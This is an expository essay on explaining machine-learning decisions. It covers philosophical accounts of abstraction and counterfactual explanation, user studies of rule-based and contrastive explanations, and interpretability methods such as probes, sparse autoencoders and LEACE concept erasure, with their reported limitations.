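The philosopher Thomas Blanchard defines one variable as more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's actual value, but not the other way round. For example, a scarlet patch must be red, but a red patch need not be scarlet. Buijsman applies this definition to the shovel. If certain pixels have certain yellow values, then the picture contains a yellow shovel, and because the shovel fills most of the picture, the picture is mostly yellow. Buijsman thinks "mostly yellow" is the best of the three explanations,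 since it seems unlikely that the classifier requires yellow in exactly those pixels.

That is a guess, but somebody could test it by showing the classifier a yellow wall and a yellow raincoat. If it outputs "banana" for both, "mostly yellow" is a better explanation than "yellow shovel" because it correctly predicts the classifier's output in more cases. The test requires a person who has the concept of yellow, but not access to the network's activations.

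Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that the most abstract variable isn't always the best, as it should be if abstract variables are better because they cover more cases. Suppose the pigeon pecks at red things and also when it gets food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the cerebellum. Call anything on this list "something stimulating". We could then say that the pigeon pecked at the scarlet patch because the patch was something stimulating. This variable is more abstract than "red" and correctly covers every case in which the pigeon pecks, but it is a terrible explanation because it amounts to a list of the things that make the pigeon peck.

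Blanchard answers that an explanation should be both specific and abstract, but that specificity comes first. "Red" is more specific than "something stimulating" because, as long as the patch is red, adding or removing food and tickles doesn't affect whether the pigeon pecks. They are irrelevant to this case, so a good explanation omits them. The same reasoning doesn't favour "scarlet" over "red", because the patch can't change to another shade, such as burgundy, and stay scarlet.

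Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a counterexample to this answer. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and at yellow, and call a thing "redow" if it is either. "Redow" is more abstract than "red", and Blanchard's test for irrelevant variables eliminates neither, because a patch can't turn yellow and stay red. His criteria therefore favour "redow", although it seems no better than "something stimulating". Yet "brightly coloured" also covers several colours, and it seems a good explanation if the pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow.

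Lemeire and Buijsman think the difference is that "brightly coloured" describes a single property. A test for it needs only one number, the brightness value in a standard colour-coding system, whereas a test for "redow" has to check for red and then for yellow. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A thousand random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than store them all, while "0001" repeated 250 times has low complexity because a short program can write it.

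For a set of things S, the complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that checks whether something belongs to S. Lemeire and Buijsman call S decomposable if one can split it into two different parts, S₁ and S₂, such that

K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ given S₁),

where the last term is the extra length needed to check for S₂ when the program for S₁ is already available, and the equation may be off by a constant. Checking for "redow" takes a check for red plus a check for yellow, so the two sides match and "redow" is decomposable. The set of all squares isn't. One could split it into large and small squares, but the programs for the two parts would need a size limit that the program for all squares does without, so the right-hand side is larger.

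The best explanation of a decision uses the largest non-decomposable set that contains the input and whose members all get the same output. For the scarlet patch, this is the set of red things, but if the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, it would be the set of scarlet things. An explanation can also combine several variables. If a classifier responds to big red rectangles, the explanation uses size, colour and shape, each of which adds something that the other two don't imply.

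The definition gives the intuitive answer in all of these cases, but it has two weaknesses, both of which Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge. First, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they use it to compare proposed explanations rather than to find the best one. Second, the length of a program depends on the programming language. They treat the difference as a constant, as is usual in the theory, but the concepts in these examples are so simple that even a small constant could reverse the result. In a language with a built-in instruction for "redow" and none for "red", "redow" would be the simple property. The definition gives the expected answers because it assumes a language that resembles ours. That assumption is sensible when the explanation is for people, but it means that the right level of abstraction depends on the choice of language as well as on the classifier.

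### The case for a simpler answer

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result without learning the model's logic. White and d'Avila Garcez object that Wachter's group gave no philosophical argument for treating counterfactuals as explanations. The precedent Wachter's group used was Robert Nozick's condition that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false, which belongs to a theory of knowledge, not of explanation.

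Their practical case doesn't depend on Nozick, though, and it has to be judged separately for each aim. It is weakest for getting a better result. White and d'Avila Garcez cite Karimi and colleagues, who showed that changing one feature often changes others. Suppose Mr Jones borrows 6 to pay for a course that raises his income to 35. His debt is now 16, and his score is 3.5 − 0.8 − 3 = −0.3, the same as when the bank first refused him. He could have predicted this if he had known the formula.

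A counterfactual can be more useful than a stated reason to someone contesting a decision. McDonnell imagines a lender that refuses an applicant and tells her that her employment contract is too short. The reason is true, but it conceals discrimination, because the system would have refused her anyway for her ethnicity. A counterfactual would have to change her ethnicity as well as her contract, since a longer contract alone wouldn't change the decision. That would give her grounds for a complaint.

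Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) offer a more philosophical defence in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They distinguish scientific explanations from everyday ones, which explain why a particular thing happened. People who ask about an automated decision want the everyday kind, which "need not appeal to general relationships or scientific laws". They also warn that the simple generalisations researchers offer as explanations are usually approximations. Newton's physics is a good approximation for most engineering but fails for the very small and the very large. Engineers know where it fails, but people given a simplified account of a classifier usually don't know where that account fails.

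White and d'Avila Garcez borrow an example from Miller to show how a simple rule can fail. Somebody thinks an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. It could be a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can describe this reasoning, because the effect of a missing wing depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs. An accurate general rule would be more complicated, and they admit that CLEAR's equations can be too complex for people without technical training. A counterfactual is narrow, but it is exactly true of the model. Mr Jones may prefer a counterfactual to an equation he can't read or a simple rule that is wrong about him.

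Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends a different kind of simplicity. People explain what they did by giving reasons, in terms of what they believed and wanted. If a town council bans tall buildings, hearing the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority is far more useful to residents than seeing scans of the councillors' brains during the vote. Zerilli thinks a machine in the same role should usually meet the same standard.

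The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess computer is to ignore its circuits and assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli applies this to a neural network that assesses prisoners for parole. Its "beliefs" are the generalisations it has learned, perhaps that a serious offence above a certain age means high risk, and its "desire" is to assign a risk score. Such an explanation is often good enough to judge whether a decision was justified if it is brief and lets people predict the network's behaviour at least as well as they can predict a person's behaviour from that person's stated reasons.

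Zerilli gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "There was snow in the picture, so it was a wolf" is enough to show that the classification was unjustified. Zerilli accepts that engineers need to look deeper when a system malfunctions or when the reasons don't predict its behaviour. But looking deeper into the network doesn't always solve the problem, because the cause may lie outside it. A medical model once linked asthma with better chances of surviving pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively.

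Zerilli disagrees with people who want an accurate account of how the network computes its answer, but is not defending bare counterfactuals. "Snow means wolf" is the kind of explanation Buijsman asks for, a generalisation that implies what would happen without the snow.

Pluralists think the word "explanation" covers several things. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds, none of which can replace the others. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explications make a particular output understandable, expectation-explanations give stable generalisations about the model, and role-explanations justify its use in a social setting. Yao also treats whether an explanation is true and whether people understand it as independent tests.

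Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes that not every explanation is contrastive. An applicant may want to know why the bank uses this model at all, and explaining why they were refused rather than approved doesn't answer that.

Pluralism makes the dispute easier to settle in particular cases. A counterfactual may be enough for someone who wants to appeal against one refusal, while an adviser who has to predict the bank's next hundred decisions needs a generalisation. But pluralism doesn't help when people receive one kind of explanation but use it as another, as Mr Jones would if he guessed a rule from his counterfactual. Whether people do this is an empirical question.

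### Vocabulary and mechanism

Arguments for concepts often combine two claims. The vocabulary claim is that an explanation needs variables at the right level, such as "red" instead of the values of a thousand pixels. The mechanism claim is that the classifier must represent those variables somewhere between its input and its output. The pigeon and shovel examples support only the vocabulary claim, because nobody in them looks inside the bird or the network.

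The vocabulary claim can hold where the mechanism claim fails, as an example of two banks shows. The first bank subtracts half of an applicant's debt from his income to get his adjusted income, and approves the loan if that is at least 30. This is the same rule as the scoring formula. The second bank has a printed table with a row for every income and a column for every debt, in whole thousands from 0 to 200. Each of the 40,401 cells contains the word "approve" or "refuse", and a clerk finds the applicant's cell and reads out the word. The two banks give the same answer to every applicant the table covers.

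Both banks refuse Mr Jones, and the same explanation is correct for both. His adjusted income is 27, and he needs 30. This explanation meets Woodward's conditions at either bank, since he would get the loan if he raised his adjusted income to 30, whether by earning 3 more or by owing 6 less. "Adjusted income" is also at the right level, because it is a single quantity and more abstract than his particular income and debt. But only the first bank calculates it. At the second bank, nothing in the table or the clerk's procedure represents adjusted income.

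The mechanism matters when somebody wants to change the system or rely on it in new conditions. If the first bank mistypes the 30 as 40, hundreds of decisions change. A misprint in the second bank's table changes one decision, and the explanation in terms of adjusted income is then false only for that applicant. An applicant with an income of 250 gets an answer from the first bank but not from the second. Nobody could predict these differences from the decisions the banks have made so far.

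A real example comes close to the second bank. Zerilli cites a study by Dressel and Farid of a tool that American courts and other agencies use to assess an offender's risk of committing another crime. The tool uses 137 variables, but the study found that two of them, the offender's age and number of previous convictions, are enough to predict its scores. As far as is known, the tool isn't a neural network. A short description in familiar terms predicts its behaviour, however it uses the other 135 variables.

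Prediction isn't enough, though, as another of Zerilli's examples shows. Suppose a risk model uses criminal history and age but not race, and that race correlates with both in the data. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well. Zerilli calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to a real correlation. Although everyone understands the term, the explanation fails to explain the model's output by Woodward's standard, because changing a prisoner's race while keeping his age and criminal history the same would not change his score. One can discover this by checking what the model takes as input and how the output responds, without finding a concept in its activations.

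The broadest explanations may not concern the mechanism of any particular model. Buijsman describes a classifier that recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers in the picture, because anglers like to be photographed holding them. The explanation is that fingers and tench appeared together in the training pictures, so relying on fingers was an easy way to be accurate. Engineers can conclude from this explanation that they should add pictures of tench without fingers, and it would be equally true of two networks with very different internals. A similar explanation would apply to a recruitment system that rejects women for engineering jobs.

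The internals can still matter to the choice of vocabulary. Lemeire and Buijsman return to the pigeon and imagine that scientists study its brain and find that a bright colour, food and a tickle all set off a similar process in one region, which causes the pecking. "Something stimulating" is then a good explanation and no longer an arbitrary list, because everything it covers has the same effect inside the bird. The same could happen with a classifier if images with nothing obvious in common all activated one intermediate feature.

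We can keep the two claims apart by specifying, as Räz proposes, both what we want to explain and what we use to explain it. Mr Jones wants an explanation of an output. He may have no interest in the model's parameters for their own sake, but information about them could still be useful to him, because the best explanation of the output might draw on them. Black-box methods explain outputs using only inputs and outputs, while methods that match activations to human concepts explain the same outputs using the model's internals. Using the internals is worth the trouble only if it yields better answers than outside tests do.

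### What people learn from explanations

If Buijsman is right, people who see only counterfactual cases should do worse than people who see a rule. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations of a system's advice on insulin doses. Some participants saw a rule with each piece of advice, for example that the system would have recommended a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. Others saw two example cases with the most relevant variable highlighted. The researchers then tested whether participants could identify the factor behind the advice and predict what the system would recommend.

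According to Buijsman, participants who saw examples did no better on either test than those given no explanation. Participants who saw rules were significantly better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting the system's advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to a single decision. The results partly support Buijsman. The rule about alcohol is itself a counterfactual, and it differs from an example mainly in covering a range of values, "one unit or less". Covering a range helped people see which variable mattered, but didn't help them predict how the system would treat the next patient.

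Buijsman cites two other findings that support the same conclusion. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, participants predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had its decision rules. Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw several explanations of single decisions generalised from them, but typically did so incorrectly. The second result is a problem for the view that a counterfactual is harmless because it makes no claim beyond one case, as readers still draw wider conclusions from it.

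Rules aren't always the best form for a generalisation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested how well people could predict a model's output using either rules or weights that show how much each attribute counts. On data about mushrooms, participants were right 78.7% of the time while they could see the rules and 65.6% while they could see the weights. Hiding the explanation made participants with rules significantly less accurate, but made little difference to those with weights. On data about wine quality, people who had learned from weights were right 72.3% of the time without the explanation in view, more often than people who had learned from rules. Both forms named the attributes, so a good vocabulary doesn't determine how to present the relation between the variables. The best form may depend on the data and on whether people need to remember the explanation.

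*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 628 participants recommended exercises to fictional people, choosing each time from a list of seven. The explanations used three concepts supplied by an expert in kinesiology: intensity, goal and preference. The expert also helped the researchers describe the people and exercises by these concepts. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without advice from an AI system, and then five more alone, which measured how much they had learned.

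One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity suits her, it serves her goals, and she can do it indoors in a group, as she prefers. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training, which many people would choose, may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility. The foil, resistance training, comes from a second model that the researchers trained on the choices of people without expert knowledge. For each aspect, a program subtracts the foil's weighted score from the recommendation's, and a language model turns the differences into sentences.

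The table gives the average share of correct answers while participants had the AI's help and after it ended. The latter is adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

| Explanation | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct during the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with the predicted foil | 47% | 56% |
| Contrastive, with the participant's own first choice as the foil | 43% | 57% |
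| Contrastive, with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Ordinary | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | 31% |

Participants learned significantly more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from ordinary ones, and their accuracy while they had help was about the same with either. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant. Ordinary explanations didn't produce significantly more learning than no AI. With the predicted foil, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

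This is good evidence for Miller's advice to leave out what fact and foil share. It is weaker evidence for using concepts, because the ordinary explanations used the same three concepts and no group had explanations without them. The experiment also measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the AI.

The study by Buçinca and colleagues does show how people respond to explanations that use familiar concepts but don't reflect how the recommendation was made. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and made it right on 71.4% of the tasks. When it was supposed to be wrong, it recommended the exercise that untrained people were most likely to choose by mistake. The explanation still compared the two exercises by the expert's weights, which had played no part in that recommendation. It was as fluent as the others and used the same concepts.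 Participants followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, whether the explanation was contrastive or ordinary. They were right on only 14% of these tasks, compared with 29% for people who had no AI.

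## How are concepts recovered from inside a trained network?

An engineer at the first of the two banks could find adjusted income by reading the program, because one line subtracts half the debt from the income. A trained network has unlabelled activations instead of such a line, so researchers who want to recover concepts have to guess how the network stores them. Nearly all of them guess that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

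### Concepts as directions

Suppose a layer of a bird classifier has only two activations. The first rises with the size of a white wing patch and also with the amount of snow in the picture, and the second rises only with the snow:

activations = (patch + snow, snow).

Each picture is then a point on a plane. More patch moves the point along (1, 0), and more snow moves it along (1, 1). The first activation alone is a poor measure of the patch because snow raises it too. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the patch exactly. This subtraction is the same as multiplying the activations by 1 and −1 and adding the results, so it also defines a direction, (1, −1).

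The patch therefore has two directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the first one, (1, 0), the encoding direction, because the activations move along it when the concept changes. They call (1, −1) the decoding direction, because it is the one that measures the concept. In the simplest version of their model, the activations x are

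x = αs + βd,

where s is the encoding direction, α is the amount of the concept, and βd is everything unrelated to it. The decoding direction w must satisfy w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so that w·x = α. If we know w, we can estimate s by dividing the covariance of x and w·x by the variance of w·x. This shows how much each activation changes, on average, when the measured amount of the concept rises by 1.

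Confusing the two directions leads to errors. Someone who adds (1, −1) to the activations, intending to raise only the patch, raises it by 2 but also lowers the snow by 1. If the predicted class then changes, the reduction in snow may be responsible.

Doumanoglou and colleagues say that the main evidence that networks represent concepts as directions is how well simple linear classifiers work on the activations of deep networks. But some concepts may need more than one direction. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. A network that stored hue as a circle would need a plane, and no single direction in that plane would represent hue.

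### Learning directions from labelled pictures

The oldest method is to collect pictures with and without a concept, record the network's activations for them, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Researchers call this classifier a probe, and its weights form a decoding direction. With enough pictures, a probe for the patch in the example would learn (1, −1) or a multiple of it.

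TCAV (Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses a probe to test whether a concept matters to a class. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) gives the usual example, in which the concept is stripes and the class is zebra. The researcher trains a probe to distinguish pictures of stripes from other pictures, then measures how the zebra logit changes when the activations move slightly in the probe's direction. A later method, RCAV, measures the change in the class probability and compares it with the effect of moving in random directions. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, RCAV originally moved the activations in the decoding direction, and Pahde and colleagues later recommended the encoding direction, which avoids the mistake with the snow.

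Both methods can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for.

### Finding directions without labels

CRAFT, a method from 2023, looks for concepts in the activations themselves. It records the activations for many image crops in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each activation. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and satisfy

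A ≈ UWᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. For example, three crops might have the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3). Two concept vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), are enough to describe them. The first crop is twice the first vector, the second crop is the second vector, and the third crop is the sum of the first two crops. The amounts can't be negative, so one concept can't cancel another. For a new picture, the program keeps W fixed and finds the amounts that fit best.

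The method, known as non-negative matrix factorisation, doesn't name the concepts, so a person has to look at the crops that contain the most of each concept and decide what they have in common. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested whether such crops show what a class depends on. They took images that a network had assigned to a class, gave more weight to the activations that favoured the class, and extracted four concepts. For each concept they found a matching crop that the network did not assign to the class, then joined the four crops into one image. The network assigned the joined image to the class for 911 of 1,000 classes.

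The network classified the four "basketball" crops separately as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but it gave their combination a 0.96 probability of being a basketball. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, were together enough for a probability of 0.87. The combined crops therefore contain enough information for the network to predict the class, but the test can't identify which property of the jersey mattered.

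Factorisation usually produces a short list, and Visser and colleagues extracted ten concepts for each class. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as the idea that a network represents more features than it has activations. This can work if only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder first computes a long list of feature values z from the activations x, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

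z = σ(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c.

The function σ sets many of the values to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations and the second adds up the feature values, which penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives shorter lists but larger errors. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. In Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the standard autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active for each word or word fragment.

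There are too many features to label by hand, so researchers use language models. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "sentiment terms". Another uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the share of correct predictions is the description's score.

### Borrowing names from captions

CLIP is a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training makes the lists similar when picture and caption belong together. These lists are called embeddings. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses CLIP to find named concepts in other image classifiers:

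1. Write several captions that mention a concept, such as "forest", and average their embeddings to get a concept vector.
2. Centre the picture embeddings and the concept vectors on their averages, because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions.
3. Run training pictures through both the classifier's encoder and CLIP, and fit a linear map, Tz + d, that predicts CLIP's embedding from the classifier's activations z with the smallest average squared error.
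4. Measure the strength of "forest" in a new picture by the cosine similarity between its mapped activations and the concept vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

This method requires no labelled pictures, so it is easy to test hundreds of concepts. Least squares fits the map separately for every direction in CLIP's space, so apart from the scaling in the last step, measuring "forest" this way is the same as training a probe to predict CLIP's score for "forest" instead of human labels. If most of the forest pictures contain deer, a classifier that represents only deer could still get a high score for "forest".

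### Decoded, used and correctly named

A named direction can seem like stronger evidence than it is. It may support any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it means for the white patch | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | A probe can tell from the activations whether a picture has a patch | Accuracy on new pictures |
| The network uses the concept | The patch's representation affects the logits | Change the activations and run the head |
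| The name is right | The direction responds to patches and not to snow | Pictures with only one of the two |

A network may represent the white patch because an early layer detects all light areas, even though no later layer uses this information to distinguish magpies from crows. Or the network may use a direction that someone has named "white patch" but that mainly responds to snow. Intervening on that direction would change the predicted class and seem to confirm the name.

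Wrong names for features are hard to notice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and on an untrained copy with random weights. Descriptions of features from the random copy could also score highly. A description can accurately identify which texts activate a feature even when the feature reflects only the words in the text and a random mixture of numbers.

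### Erasing a concept

To find out whether a network uses a concept, we can remove the concept from the activations and see what happens to the output. The simplest way is to subtract the activations' projection onto the concept's direction. For activations a and a direction ŵ of length 1, the result is

a − (a·ŵ)ŵ.

Visser and colleagues remove concepts from an image classifier in this way. The formula works well when the concept's direction is at right angles to everything else, but the patch's direction is not at right angles to the snow's. Projecting out the encoding direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, snow), which removes the patch but also the snow in the first activation. Projecting out the decoding direction, (1, −1), leaves snow + ½ patch in both activations, so the patch is still there.

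Iterative null-space projection tries to remove the remainder by training a probe, projecting out its direction, and repeating with a new probe until probes do no better than guessing. In the bird example, the second probe would find the direction (1, 1), because both activations still rise with the patch. Projecting that out leaves nothing, so the method also erases the information about snow. The same happens on a larger scale in real networks. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions from a layer of BERT, a language model, but a probe could still do better than guessing.

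LEACE, the method that the paper introduces, removes the concept in one step:

r(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of the activations. The matrix M rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and M⁺ reverses M's transformation. The formula subtracts the resulting part from the original activations. If patch and snow vary independently, LEACE turns (patch + snow, snow) into (average patch + snow, snow). It measures the patch along (1, −1) but removes it along (1, 0), so the snow doesn't change. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to the simple projection when the activations already have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other.

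After LEACE edits the activations, no linear classifier can detect the concept better than one that gives every picture the same answer. This is true exactly when the average activations are the same with and without the concept. For the usual convex measures of error, a linear classifier can't do better than it would if we replaced each picture's activations with the average for its group. If both groups have the same average, the replaced activations are all identical, so the classifier must give every picture the same answer. Among the linear methods that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least.

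*LEACE* shows that the layers where probes best detect a concept can differ from the layers where the network relies on it most. The experiments erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well it could still fill in missing words. Probes detect parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing them before layer 8 had only a mild effect, and the largest effect came in layer 11. When the experiments used null-space projection instead, the largest effect came in layer 6. Since that method removed hundreds of dimensions and LEACE only 17, the loss of other information may explain the difference.

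Erasing almost anything can damage a network, so the researchers also erased random directions for comparison. When they erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, another language model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Erasing parts of speech with an older, cruder method raised the error to 3.24, which would have made that information seem much more important than it is.

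### What erasure can miss

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but most of a network isn't linear. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a bird has a patch, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it has none, with all four equally common. The average is (0, 0) in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two activations is always 1 with a patch and −1 without one, and a later layer can learn to compute it. The classifier could therefore depend entirely on the patch even though a test with LEACE would show no effect.

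*LEACE* conjectures that, in general, it is impossible to hide a concept from all non-linear classifiers without destroying other information. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form. Tests with LEACE are therefore more informative when erasure changes the output than when it doesn't.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that even linear information can survive erasure within a class. They studied networks that turn chest X-rays into activations, which hospitals might share so that others can train a program to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition have a chest tube, which reveals how they have been treated, so the researchers used LEACE to erase information about the tube from the activations. A linear classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Patients with and without a tube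 can have the same average activations overall because a difference between the diagnoses offsets a difference within each of them.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods whenever the two properties are associated. An eraser can't hide the tube both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping linear information about the diagnosis. They also confirm the leakage in photographs of faces, with four networks and 85 pairs of attributes. Their version of LEACE makes the averages equal within each diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself still provides some information about the tube.

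An earlier result in *LEACE* may have the same cause. Erasing gender from BERT's activations for short biographies reduced the gap between how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. The new classifier was linear, so it couldn't have detected gender across all the biographies, but it may have used differences between women and men within professions.

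Erasure can also remove too much. If most of the magpies in the data stood in snow, the patch would correlate with the snow, and LEACE would remove part of both. A fall in the magpie logit would then not show which of them the network used. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* warns that erasing one concept can change the strength of others. It proposes an eraser that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero while keeping the scores of the other concepts on its list, but it can't protect concepts that aren't listed.

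### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

If a network has a definite set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same texts in the same order, and changing only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one autoencoder to a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

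For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Some of the unmatched features had convincing descriptions. One, whose description scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A list from a single autoencoder therefore leaves out features that a person would have recognised.

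In the most detailed reply, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had a 75% chance, on average, of reappearing in another run. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. They matched features using only the decoder, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose used, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

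Removing stable features also had a much larger effect on the rebuilt activations and on GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features more often concerned spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

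The unstable features were not random, because together they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run. One autoencoder might divide the plane containing the circle of hues into red, green and blue, and another into orange, turquoise and violet. Both sets of features would describe the same plane, but few individual features would match, which may explain the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature learned from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

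This rebuts the claim that the features are artifacts of the autoencoder, at least for GPT-2. It helps less with naming one of the unstable features in an explanation, because the name refers to a direction and only the plane is reproducible.

Training on more data makes features more consistent across autoencoders, but only to some extent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million word fragments. An autoencoder trained on 5 million fragments rebuilt the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict rule, rising to 29% with 50 million fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features remained unstable even after training on 10 billion. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of two autoencoders will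 agree with enough data if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. The plane of hues violates the last condition regardless of the amount of data.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so researchers have asked whether they do better than simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes, trained on a language model's activations, with probes trained on autoencoder features across 113 text classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The researchers expected the features to help most when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. But adding autoencoder probes to a researcher's usual methods produced no consistent improvement, and the autoencoder probes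 often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses for autoencoders. They used labeled tasks, where probes work best. Someone who doesn't know which concepts to look for can't train a probe, but can read through an autoencoder's features. A fair test of that use would have to measure how many useful discoveries it leads to, rather than accuracy on known concepts.

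Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose training they had restricted. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder did. In a third, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In their summary, they report the comparison on four standard measures.

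| Measure | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept from the features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a thing without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully fixed parts reproduced only about 60% of the variation and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

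*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this criticism. Rerunning the concept-detection test on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed, moved its score so much that a difference below 0.035 between single runs, such as the 0.03 gap in the table, means little. Two other standard measures, which test the effects of removing features, can fall during training, as though an untrained autoencoder were better. The most reliable test Chanin found was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but even that did not reliably separate similar designs.

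Researchers can check recovered features directly on artificial data because they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions and made some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so training tends to miss it, even though it might distinguish two similar birds.

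### What the reconstruction leaves out

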